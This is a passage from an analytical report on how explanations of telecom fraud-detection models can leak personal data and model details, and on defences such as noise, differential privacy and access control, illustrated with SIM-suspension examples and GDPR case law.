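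The same balancing would be harder for the operator in the midwife's case. A month of call records reveals far more than the start date of a contract, and losing a phone line is much more serious than an entry in SCHUFA's files. The BGH also confirmed that the operator must prove that its processing is necessary. If a court applied this to the suspension, the midwife would not have to prove that blocking her outgoing calls would have been enough.

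## What an explanation reveals about people and models

The letter explaining the midwife's suspension states how many calls she makes and how often she changes phones. Anyone who reads it learns those facts and can use simple arithmetic to work out how the operator scores fraud. A reader could have guessed some of this from the suspension alone, so only the rest counts as *explanation leakage*.

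Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They measure leakage by comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation:

leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

A is the attack, M measures its success, o is the model's ordinary output, such as "suspended", and e is the explanation. K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries the attacker can send to the model. K and Q must be the same on both sides of the subtraction. If M measures the attack's errors instead, the order of subtraction is reversed.

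Suppose half of all suspended subscribers changed handsets last month. A neighbour who knows only that the midwife's SIM was suspended has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether she changed hers. After reading her letter, the neighbour is always right, so the letter leaked 50 percentage points on this question. The shop assistant who sold her the new phone already knew about the change, so the letter leaked nothing to them.

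An explanation can expose information about several parties, not only the person who receives it.

| Whose information | What an explanation could reveal |
|---|---|
| The person it concerns | Their inputs, such as 20 calls a day |
| People in the training data | That the operator trained the model on their records |
| Other subscribers | That the operator suspects somebody the person calls |
| The operator | The weights and threshold of its fraud score |

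### One letter gives away the formula

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) begins with a linear model. Its gradient is the same for every record and equals the model's weights, so one gradient explanation is enough to copy the model. An operator that explained the courier's suspension this way would send the numbers 0.02, 0.4 and 0.1, the whole fraud formula.

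The fuller of the two notices drafted earlier for the courier reveals just as much. It states the threshold, and a reader can find the three weights by dividing each listed contribution (0.4, 0.3 and 0.2) by the matching input. Even without the contributions, a reader could work out some of the weights from the sentence about making fewer than 15 calls. Five fewer calls lower the score from 0.9 to exactly 0.8, so each call adds 0.02.

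The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose another suspended customer gets hold of a report that contains only the courier's SHAP values compared with the average subscriber: 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. This customer has already worked out the weights from their own letter, which also states the averages, and can now calculate the courier's record:

- **Calls per day:** 5 + 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 20
- **Share of calls to new numbers:** 0.25 + 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75
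- **Handset changes:** 0 + 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2

The report contained no call data, yet the result is exact. If the formula includes the bonus of 0.1 for making many calls mostly to new numbers, the SHAP values are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2. The same calculation gives 22.5 calls, a share of 0.875 and 2 handset changes, which is close but wrong. Most real classifiers combine features in many such ways, so an attacker has to estimate, and researchers have measured how accurate the estimates are.

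### Copying a model

In 2018 Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers in two ways, one using only the original's outputs and the other also using its gradients. The table shows how many queries each method needed.

| Model copied | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network for handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network for handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
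| The same type of network for colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

The convolutional copy reached 95 per cent accuracy on the digits with those 10 queries. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger networks. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients around each input, made almost no difference.

Milli and colleagues also proved a result for neural networks with one hidden layer, under certain conditions on the weights. Such a network is linear in pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border. An attacker who finds two neighbouring points with different gradients can subtract one gradient from the other to get the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of inputs.

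Operators are unlikely to send customers gradients, but counterfactuals can also help an attacker copy a model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) built a copy that agreed with about 93 per cent of a model's decisions on US census data after 1,000 queries, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, using counterfactuals that each gave the smallest change within a neighbourhood that would alter the decision. This second result matters more for operators because random forests are common in fraud detection.

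The attacker in these experiments could send the model any record, but a fraudster who wants to know how an operator scores 30 calls a day has to make the calls, wait, and perhaps lose the SIM. Somebody running SIM boxes can lose ten cards at little expense, but not a thousand. An explanation that cuts the number of queries a hundredfold could therefore make copying a fraud model worthwhile, although the experiments did not test this guess about costs.

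### Who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was in the data on which a model was trained. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that explanations can help with this. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. Close to the boundary, small changes in the input matter more, so the gradients there tend to be larger and more uneven. The attack therefore calculates

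Var(v) = Σ (vᵢ − μ)²

where vᵢ is the explanation's value for input i and μ is the average of these values. If the result is below a certain threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records with 600 inputs and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. It failed on census and diabetes records, where the models did about as well on new records as on old ones, and on images, where the variance fluctuated too much. On artificial data with 100 inputs or fewer, the explanations were almost unrelated to membership. Hegde and Shah's fraud data had only 17 attributes, so this attack would probably reveal little about membership for a model like theirs. It would reveal nothing when used on the SIM formula, because everybody's gradient is the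 same.

Shokri and colleagues also found that explanations added nothing for an attacker who already knew how wrong the model's prediction was for each record. Under the 2026 definition, the explanations leaked nothing to that attacker, although the attack could also work without this knowledge.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an attack of this kind on image classifiers with seven explanation methods. The attack was right in 59 to 62 per cent of cases on a dataset with ten types of image, and in 71 to 78 per cent on one with a hundred types. It was less dangerous than these averages suggest. When the attacker accepted only one non-member in every 1,000 being wrongly identified as a member, the attack identified between one and six of every 1,000 members, compared with one by guessing.

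Their own attack identified up to 10 per cent of members on the smaller dataset at the same rate of false accusations. However, they prepared it with non-members from a different type of data, and without that step it identified at most 0.52 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the different type of data.

In 2019, Shokri and colleagues found that attacks using LIME explanations did no better than guessing, and they suspected that methods of this type were safe. The newest result contradicts this. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, November 2026) uses LIME's formula to estimate how far a record lies from the decision boundary. After calibration on about 30 records whose membership the attacker already knows, the attack needs one explanation per person and succeeds at rates of up to 0.95, the best result across several datasets. However, an attacker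 may struggle to find 30 suitable records for a fraud model.

The harm depends on how the operator chose its training data. If it used data from all its customers, membership reveals little more than that the midwife is a customer. If it used only accounts it had investigated, membership reveals that the operator once suspected her.

Some explanations directly reveal the training records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset from such explanations when the records had many inputs. Unusual records tended to influence more decisions, which put members of minorities at greater risk. An operator would create a similar problem by telling a customer "your usage resembles these three fraud cases" and attaching the details.

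### Reconstructing a person's record

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, extended the calculation from the SIM example to models without a simple formula. They approximate each Shapley value as

sᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x⁰ᵢ) + ε

Here xᵢ is the person's input, x⁰ᵢ is the same input in the comparison record, fᵢ is the effect of that input alone, and ε is an error. In the SIM formula, fᵢ multiplies the input by its weight and ε is zero.

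Researchers tested two attackers on models running on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The first had records similar to the target's, as a competitor might. It sent them to the model and trained a small neural network to turn the explanations back into inputs. With 100 queries, the reconstructed inputs were off by 10 per cent of their range on average. The second had no such records, so it sent random ones. For each input, it averaged the random values whose Shapley values were close to the target's. It recovered at least 30 per cent of the inputs, with an average error of 14 per cent.

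Random forests were harder to attack than neural networks. With 100 queries, the attacker without similar records recovered 28 to 45 per cent of the inputs from random forests and 39 to 95 per cent from neural networks, depending on the dataset. Both attackers did best on the inputs that influenced the output most, which are also the ones a suspended customer most needs to know about.

On census data, the average error was 0.077 with Shapley values and 0.193 when the attacker drew values at random from similar records. The difference of 0.116 slightly overstates how much the explanations leaked, because the random draws used neither the model's decision nor its explanation. LIME explanations gave an error of 0.188, so they barely helped in this attack.

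Leaving a sensitive attribute out of the model does not necessarily protect it. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations even when the model had never used them. The explanations reflected correlations between the omitted attribute and other inputs.

These attacks matter mainly when a report leaves out the inputs. The courier's letter has to list them so that the courier can check them, and anyone who steals the letter can read them directly. But an operator might send SHAP values without the inputs to a software supplier, believing that the values contain no personal data. Luo and colleagues point out that companies may pass explanations to outside providers for analysis and underestimate how sensitive they are.

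The closest example to a home internet connection comes from energy use. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, consider software that forecasts a household's electricity consumption from its appliances. They argue that its SHAP values could reveal when people are at home, cook or sleep. For example, a forecast that consistently depends on the kettle at seven in the morning suggests a routine. However, most of the attacks they define concern membership in the training data, so their paper supports that risk better than the risk of revealing daily routines.

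### What the 25 studies show together

Oksuz and colleagues counted 13 studies on copying models, nine on inferring whether a record was in the training data, and four on reconstructing data, with one study in two groups. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. The risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, what the attacker wants and what they already know. More detail increases the risk only if it helps with the particular attack.

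They also decline to rank the attacks, because many studies changed several things at once. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), for instance, developed a strong membership attack that used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

A few studies come closer to the definition. Yan and colleagues (2022) trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 on a set of colour photographs. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' (2026) membership attack on brain-wave recordings, accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent when the attacker also received counterfactuals.

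The evidence comes mostly from images and from tables such as census, credit and hospital records. A few experiments used cybersecurity data, but the review lists no telecom dataset. Call records might leak more or less than these, and the published figures don't show which.

### Five ways to get an explanation

An attacker can be someone other than the customer who asked for the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways of getting an explanation, which the following table applies to a network.

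| How the attacker gets the explanation | Network example |
|---|---|
| The operator provides it in answer to the attacker's own request | A fraudster asks why the operator suspended one of their SIMs |
| The attacker derives it from the model's decisions | A fraudster runs SIMs at 13, 14, 15 and 16 calls a day and notes which ones stop working |
| The operator made it for somebody else | The courier posts the letter online, or a thief copies the complaint files |
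| The attacker has inside access | An engineer looks at explanations produced while testing the model |
| The operator published a summary of the whole model | A fraudster studies a surrogate decision tree on the operator's website |

The fraudster with the four SIMs can find the threshold without reading a letter. If each card also sends three quarters of its calls to new numbers and changes handsets twice, the cards at 15 and 16 calls stop working. An operator that refuses all explanations can therefore still reveal its threshold to someone with enough SIM cards, while the courier learns nothing. Experiments also support the point that withholding explanations may not prevent disclosure. Xuejun Zhao and colleagues (2021) reconstructed images more accurately by training a substitute for the explanations that a model did not provide.

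The more common risk is probably that a customer asks for an explanation of a decision about them and someone else misuses it. A suspended SIM may not receive text messages, so the operator may have to send the explanation to a postal address or email account that a partner or employer can also open.

Oksuz and colleagues cite Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022), who found that a global surrogate can reveal more about whose records were in the training data than the model it imitates. A tree that the fraud team made for its own use may therefore be unsuitable for publication, even if it contains no customer names, especially since a published summary is hard to withdraw.

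### Other subscribers in the explanation

Even an explanation that names nobody can reveal something about other subscribers if the fraud model also uses their accounts.

Suppose the operator adds 0.1 to a subscriber's score for each person they regularly call whose SIM it has suspended. In July, it writes to the midwife that this input contributed 0.2 to her score. She stops calling her cousin, and when she asks again in August, the contribution has fallen to 0.1. If nothing else has changed, she now knows that the operator suspended her cousin's SIM, even though neither letter named anyone.

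Small comparison groups can cause the same problem. An average over a million subscribers reveals almost nothing about any of them. But if a letter compares a shop with the average for business lines in its village, and there are only two including the shop's, the owner can work out the other business's figure. If the average is 20 calls a day and the shop makes 10, the other business makes 30.

A reply about congestion is also about other people. "Your connection was slow between eight and nine because the cell was full" reveals little in a city, where hundreds of phones may share the cell. In a remote cell with two households, one learns from it that the other was online. A counterfactual such as "you would have had full speed if the cell had carried 20 megabits per second less" would reveal more, because it also gives a rough idea of how much the neighbours were using.

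An explanation can reveal sensitive information even when many people use the network. If the network slowed ordinary broadband to make room for a slice reserved for emergency services, a full explanation would reveal that police or ambulance crews were probably active nearby. The operator could say only that higher-priority traffic needed the capacity, but then the customer could not judge whether the priority was justified.

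These cases are inferred from how the explanations would work, and the review lists no experiment that measured them. The arithmetic is simple, so the risk in very small groups is almost certainly real. How often actual letters would allow such calculations is unknown and depends on which inputs operators use.

### Reasons that help an intruder

Milli and colleagues mention that people may find it easier to game a model once they know how it works. They tested copying a model but not evading it, and copying is only a first step towards evasion.

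A fraudster who learns only that fewer than 15 calls a day would have kept the SIM active, and changes nothing else, can make 14. One who knows all three weights in the SIM formula can keep the same handset and call only a fixed list of numbers, so that the score depends only on the number of calls. That fraudster can make 39 calls a day, which gives a score of 0.78. Knowing the complete formula therefore allows 25 more calls per card per day.

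Even so, 39 calls a day is a low limit for a SIM box, which may need to carry hundreds. Call volume is closely tied to the fraud itself, so the fraudster has to buy more cards to stay under the limit. The formula therefore still makes fraud more expensive after everybody knows it.

A detector that relies on a shortcut has no such protection. An intruder who learned that the first netUnicorn detectors relied on the time-to-live counter could change its starting value and keep guessing passwords at the same speed.

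## Methods that limit what an explanation reveals

An operator can make an explanation less precise, change the model behind it, or control who receives it. Each method protects only some secrets.

| Method | What it helps to hide | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping contributions | Extreme values in the explained person's record | Ordinary values and the model's weights |
| Adding noise | The explained person's inputs | The model, if an attacker collects enough explanations |
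| Showing only the top few inputs | Minor inputs | The inputs that mattered most |
| Rounding counterfactuals into bands | The exact threshold | The explained person's record |
| Training with differential privacy | Who was in the training data | The explained person's inputs and the model |
| Limiting queries | The model, from someone with few accounts | Reports that somebody steals |
| Controlling access to stored reports | The explained person's inputs | Whatever the rightful recipient can work out |

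### Clipping and showing fewer inputs

*Clipping* sets a limit on each contribution and replaces anything beyond it with the limit. If the operator clips SHAP values to between −0.3 and 0.3, the courier's contributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 stay the same. The telephone fundraiser, who makes 40 calls a day, has contributions of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which become 0.3, 0.3 and 0. A thief who knows the weights and works backwards from the clipped values would infer 20 calls a day instead of 40. But the fundraiser's explanation is misleading, because the calls counted more than twice as much as the clipped value indicates.

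The operator can also leave out small contributions, a practice researchers call masking. This hides minor inputs but still reveals the influential ones, which attackers reconstruct best. Masking also fails if the remaining figures reveal the missing one. If a report shows that the courier scored 0.7 above average and lists contributions of 0.3 and 0.2, the third must be 0.2.

### Rounding counterfactuals into bands

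The explanation "fewer than 15 calls a day would have kept your SIM active" reveals the weight of each call. The operator could instead round down and write "fewer than 10 calls a day", which is still true because even 10 calls would have given a score of 0.7. A fraudster who assumes that making ten fewer calls lowers the score by 0.1, exactly to the threshold, will estimate a weight of 0.01 per call, half the real one.

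The courier may now believe that only halving the number of calls would have helped. Oksuz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between making counterfactuals less precise and giving people advice they can act on. The operator should also keep the bands fixed, because a fraudster could compare different bands for the same decision to narrow down the threshold.

Some counterfactuals are real customers' records, so those customers need protection too. Sharma and colleagues describe a proposal for k-anonymous counterfactuals, which are broad enough to fit at least k people. With k = 50, the operator would widen the counterfactual's values until at least 50 customers matched them.

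### Noise and differential privacy

Random noise hides the exact contributions, and differential privacy gives a rule for how much to add. Sana, Chakraborty and Islam (2026), in *A Differentially Private Federated Proximal Optimization Framework for Customer Churn Prediction*, state the condition that a randomised procedure M must meet:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε makes the results for the two datasets harder to tell apart. The number δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and is zero in the strictest version.

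The *Laplace mechanism* meets the condition with δ = 0. It adds a random number to each published figure, drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, is

scale = Δ / ε

Δ is the sensitivity, meaning the largest possible sum of the changes in the published figures when D becomes D′.

To protect the courier's inputs, the operator treats the courier's record as the whole dataset and allows any other record to replace it. Each clipped contribution can then change by at most 0.6, from −0.3 to 0.3, so the three together can change by at most 1.8. At ε = 1, the noise scale is 1.8, six times the courier's largest contribution.

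The next table shows how this affects the explanation. The last column concerns an outsider who sees only the noisy contributions and initially thinks the courier is as likely to have changed handsets as not.

| ε | Noise scale | Chance that calls still rank first | Outsider's certainty can rise from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 35% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 48% | 99.995% |
| 60 | 0.03 | 92% | Practically 100% |

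A random order would put calls first a third of the time, so the ranking is lost at ε = 1. The report also has a 45 per cent chance of showing the handset changes as *lowering* the score. At ε = 60 the ranking usually survives, but almost no privacy guarantee remains. The value in between gives an unreliable ranking and a weak guarantee. More inputs make the problem worse because they require more noise. With the same limits, the 17 attributes in Hegde and Shah's fraud data would require a noise scale of 10.2 at ε = 1.

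This calculation protects the courier's inputs from an outsider, such as a software supplier that receives SHAP values without the underlying records. It doesn't help the courier, who already knows the record and now has a worse explanation. The guarantee covers only the noisy figures, so including an exact score of 0.9 in the same report would reveal more. Oksuz and colleagues cite a similar failure with MemGuard, a defence that distorts a model's confidence scores. Attackers who also had the unprotected explanations scored 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

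### Noise that averages out

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that random noise produces a different explanation each time for the same decision. This confuses the courier and lets an attacker average out the noise. At ε = 1, the average of 10,000 versions would typically be within about 0.03 of the true contributions. An operator can prevent this by adding the noise once, storing the result and sending it every time.

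A supplier can also legitimately average 10,000 customers' noisy reports to learn almost exactly how much calls contribute to suspensions in general, although no single report reveals much.

In *HXAI*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to electricity. A protected computer in each household calculates exact SHAP values for its appliances, and the electricity company receives only noisy figures to add up. The ε values of successive answers accumulate, so each answer uses some of the household's privacy budget. Three answers at ε = 2 would exhaust a limit of 6, and the household's computer would reject the next request.

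In the best results, the rank correlation between the noisy and exact explanations was 0.999 on one dataset of household energy use, but only 0.42 on another where the importance of the inputs varied more. The guarantee also covers only one reading at a time, so it protects a single evening's cooking much better than a habit of cooking at seven. A telecom operator would probably find it most useful to divide explanations by recipient, giving the courier the exact explanation and suppliers only noisy averages.

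### Protecting the training records

The SIM calculation replaces the courier's record and leaves the model unchanged. Protecting the people in the training data requires a different calculation, in which D and D′ are training sets that differ in one customer. The operator must calculate how far that customer's record could shift an explanation. The shift is probably very small with 100,000 customers, but one record can influence every explanation the operator sends, so the privacy losses add up.

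The usual solution is to add the noise during training. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes DP-SGD, the standard method for neural networks. At each step, the software picks a random group of records and calculates how each one would change the model. It then limits the size of each change, averages the changes and adds noise. Oksuz and colleagues note that any explanation calculated only from the finished model has the same privacy guarantee, however many explanations the operator sends. If the explanation also uses a comparison group, the people in that group need separate protection.

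DP-SGD does not protect the courier's record, which arrives after training, or stop anyone from copying the model. It can also change the reasons for decisions. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of private and ordinary models were largely uncorrelated. Explanations of the private model may still be faithful to that model, but it may suspend the courier for different reasons than an ordinary model would.

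Sana and colleagues used DP-SGD on telecom data to predict which customers would leave. They combined it with *federated learning*, in which organisations train a shared model without sharing their customer records. They reported only a small loss of accuracy compared with the best model trained on pooled data. However, they simulated the four participants by splitting public datasets according to how long customers had stayed, and one of those datasets describes a fictional company.

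Decision trees need another method. Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, choose each test in the tree at random, giving a test a weight of

exp(ε × gain / (2 × sensitivity))

where the gain measures how much the test improves the predictions. Good tests are therefore more likely, but not certain. On home energy data split among 20 simulated participants, the error at ε = 0.01 was only 1.18 per cent higher than without privacy, though the order of the most important inputs changed. The real protection is probably weaker than 0.01 suggests, because the algorithm spends that amount again at each test along a path and adds no noise to the predictions at the end points.

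### Noisy explanations in a shared fraud detector

Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, compared noise in the explanations with noise in the model. They used 10,000 card payments, half of them fraudulent, and divided the training data among three simulated institutions. An attacker tried to tell from the SHAP values whether a payment had been in the training data. A detection score of about 0.5 means the attacker did no better than guessing.

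| System | Attacker's accuracy | Detection score | Top ten inputs that stayed in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on pooled data | 61.67% | 0.901 | 100% |
| Federated model | 51.58% | 0.899 | 100% |
| Federated model, noisy SHAP values | 49.75% | 0.899 | 80% |
| Federated model, noise in the trees | 49.92% | 0.504 | 70% |

Adding noise to the finished trees ruined the detector, but adding it to the explanations left the detector's decisions unchanged. The evidence that the noise improved privacy is much weaker, because most of the drop in the attacker's accuracy came from federated training. With only 1,200 test cases, the attacker's accuracy of 51.58 per cent could easily be due to chance, so there was little leakage left for the noise to remove. The figures also come from a single random draw.

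The stated ε of 1.2 is too low. Gul and Homayounvala clipped the length of each list of SHAP values (the square root of the sum of squares) to 0.8, but Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes. With 40 inputs, this sum can reach about 10, so if they set the noise scale to 0.8 ÷ 1.2, the strict guarantee is closer to ε = 15. Noise of that size would also hide most of the 40 contributions to a single decision. The 80 per cent overlap therefore probably describes rankings across many payments, and a single noisy explanation might be nearly useless to the customer who received it.

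### DeepLeak

DeepLeak, which Ben Hmida and colleagues presented in January 2026, also looks for settings that make explanations reveal less about the training records. It tested 15 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and anchors, on three image datasets.

For methods with adjustable settings, the software tries different combinations and keeps those that leak little information and remain stable. For methods without such settings, it clips the values, then sets weak ones to zero, then adds noise.

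Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the new settings reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their utility on average. For SHAP on pictures of traffic signs, the share of training records that the attack identified fell from 28.8 to 0.29 per cent, measured at a rate of one false match per 1,000 other records. For Anchors, the attack still identified 20 per cent on one of the other datasets.

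The researchers measured utility as stability, by changing an image slightly and recording the largest resulting change in its explanation. They had considered a measure of fidelity but found it inconsistent, with values between 10 and 100 for some methods and between 1,000 and 40,000 for others. A blurred explanation can be very stable. For one method on the traffic signs, clipping, masking and noise together made explanations 89 per cent less sensitive to small changes, which counts as better utility. The 3.3 per cent is therefore a poor measure of whether the explanations still described the model correctly.

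DeepLeak offers no formal guarantee, and it chooses its settings by testing them against its own attack, so a different attack might find more training records. But it doesn't change the model, whereas DP-SGD reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10 per cent in the same study. DP-SGD leaked less than DeepLeak with some explanation methods and far more with others, including SHAP on the traffic-sign data, where the attack still found 8.23 per cent of the training records.

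### Copying a model despite the noise

A defence that makes it harder to identify training records may do little to prevent an attacker from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers slightly distorted an image classifier's explanations before an attacker used them to train a copy. The copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and by 0.65 on other colour photographs.

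The SIM example suggests why small distortions fail to prevent copying. A fraudster with the courier's usage can estimate the weight of the calls by dividing their noisy contribution by the 15 calls above average. At ε = 60 the typical error is 0.002, a tenth of the true weight of 0.02. At ε = 1 it is 0.12, so a single explanation reveals almost nothing about the weight, but 10,000 of them would reveal it about as well as one explanation at ε = 60. Protection against copying therefore depends on the amount of noise relative to the number of explanations an attacker can collect.

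Differential privacy can give counterfactuals stronger protection. The same review describes a study by Ezzeddine and colleagues in which counterfactuals generated this way reduced an attacker's success towards the level possible from the model's decisions alone. They were still of some use to people who wanted to change the outcome.

### Spreading the contributions

Sharma and colleagues change how the model learns instead of altering its explanations. Their method, *SHAP entropy regularisation*, rewards a model for spreading its contributions over many inputs. It first divides the size of each SHAP value by the total, so that the shares pᵢ add up to 1, and then calculates the entropy

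H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is high when the inputs contribute equally and low when a few dominate. With natural logarithms, the courier's contributions have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three inputs, and the fundraiser's have 0.61. The model then learns to minimise

prediction error + λ × (α − H)²

where α is the target entropy and λ sets how much that target matters.

They tested the method on electricity forecasts for three British houses. One measure was how similarly the model ranked the inputs for new and training records, on the theory that similar rankings help an attacker recognise training data.

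| House | Forecast error, ordinary model | Forecast error, their method | Rank correlation, ordinary model | Rank correlation, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.289 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.724 | 0.584 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.479 | 0.399 |

The rankings became less similar in all three houses. Forecast errors rose by about 11 per cent in two houses and fell by 15 per cent in the third. In every house, a model trained with differential privacy had more similar rankings than the ordinary model, so by this measure its explanations would be easier to exploit.

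These are indirect measures of privacy. Sharma and colleagues call them attacks, but they do not report how often an attacker identified a training record or a household's routine. Entropy is especially weak evidence because the method trains the model to raise it. One advantage over adding noise is that an exact explanation of the new model remains exact. But if a fraud model relied a little on each of 17 inputs, the courier would get a long list without a main reason.

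### Limiting queries and access to reports

Limiting the number of explanations per customer makes a model harder to copy, but it cannot protect the SIM formula, because one full letter reveals it. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that attackers can spread their requests over many identities, and a fraudster who runs SIM boxes already has many cards, perhaps under different names. Each person has their own right to an explanation, so an operator cannot refuse the courier a first one on the grounds that other customers have used up a privacy budget. A reasonable limit would be one full explanation per suspension, with a copy of it if the courier asks again.

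None of these methods protects a report that somebody steals after the operator has made it for the courier. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, recommends giving people access to explanations according to their role. Oksuz and colleagues add encryption, limits on how long reports are kept, and logs of who opened them. At a phone company, the employee handling the courier's complaint would see the full report, while an engineer checking the model would see contributions without a name or number.

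These ordinary security measures greatly benefit the courier because the explanation can stay exact. They do not protect against its rightful recipient, who may be a fraudster. The operator should also keep the report at least until the deadline for challenging the suspension has passed.

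## Whether a faithful explanation can also be private

Each method for limiting what an explanation reveals has a drawback or still leaves something exposed, which suggests that an operator cannot fully respect both the courier's right to an explanation and everyone's right to privacy. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) takes roughly this view, stating that "Privacy and Transparency have opposite goals."

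1. The law requires the operator to tell the courier something true about how it used the courier's data.
2. Anything informative about a model trained on people's records reveals something about those people.
3. Protecting them means removing information from the explanation.
4. Every operator must therefore explain too little or reveal too much.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated and false premise that the law forbids every leak. The GDPR's preamble describes data protection as a right that organisations and courts must balance against other rights, and the Court of Justice relied on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). If an explanation made an outsider 51 per cent sure, instead of 50, that the midwife was in the training data, it would leak something, but a court probably wouldn't object. The argument could still be right about some decisions, so its stated premises are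 worth testing.

### How much truth the law requires

The law requires a true explanation but not a complete one. In CK's case, the Austrian court's expert thought she should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court asked for far less. If it had adopted the expert's proposal, an operator would have had to send the courier its whole fraud formula and a year of scores, presumably including other subscribers', and a conflict between explanation and privacy would have been almost unavoidable.

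Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, objects that this leaves people with a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation", because the company chooses what to disclose and the customer cannot check it. This is too strong as a reading of the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her. The Court held that the company must explain any difference between that score and the one it used. But CK could tell that something was wrong only because the score contradicted the refusal, and the courier would usually have no such clue.

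### What has to leak

An explanation can be informative without exposing the people in the training data, because it can describe people in general rather than particular people. Suppose a model shows that subscribers who often change handsets are more likely to be fraudsters. This describes subscribers as a group, and the model would almost certainly show it without the midwife's record. Differential privacy relies on the same distinction, and its protection of the training records extends to explanations of the model. If an engineer chose the weights 0.02, 0.4 and 0.1 by hand, there are no training records to expose.

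Explanations of ordinary models leak personal data more often than an operator might assume. Ben Hmida and colleagues found that common explanation methods on their default settings leaked up to 74.9 per cent more about membership in the training data than earlier work had reported. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety because, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes, a stronger one might succeed.

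Private training limits how much each record can influence the model, so accuracy tends to fall more for small or hard-to-predict groups, such as couriers and midwives among phone customers. Protecting the training data could therefore lead to more wrongful suspensions among the people most likely to need an explanation, although nobody seems to have measured this for fraud models.

### What protection takes away

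Adding noise removes information. *Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes experiments on tabular, text and image data in which explanations became worse as the privacy guarantee became stricter. One group also suggested a three-way trade-off between privacy, explanation quality and model accuracy.

But some privacy protections don't make an explanation less faithful. Restricting who may open the courier's report changes none of its figures. Private training does change the model, but if the operator uses the private model to suspend SIMs, the courier is entitled to an explanation of that model, and it can be exact. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* measured how well explanations of a private model can stand in for those of the ordinary one, which is a different question.

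The general argument therefore fails, but a narrower conflict remains when the fact a subscriber needs is also about someone else, or is one a fraudster wants to know.

### Leaks that seem harmless

The courier already knows about the 20 calls a day, so a letter giving that number reveals nothing to the courier, but someone else may read it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend separately naming the person who requests an explanation, the person whose data it concerns, and the attacker. On a family contract, a father may be the customer while his daughter uses the SIM, and the operator may not know that she exists. A letter explaining a decision about her SIM would tell him that three quarters of her calls went to new numbers and that she had changed phones twice.

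A rounded counterfactual, such as "fewer than 10 calls a day would have kept your SIM active", can be true, but it is not sufficient on its own because it covers only one of the three inputs. The letter would also have to mention the other two and, under the German SCHUFA judgments, give some account of how much each one counted.

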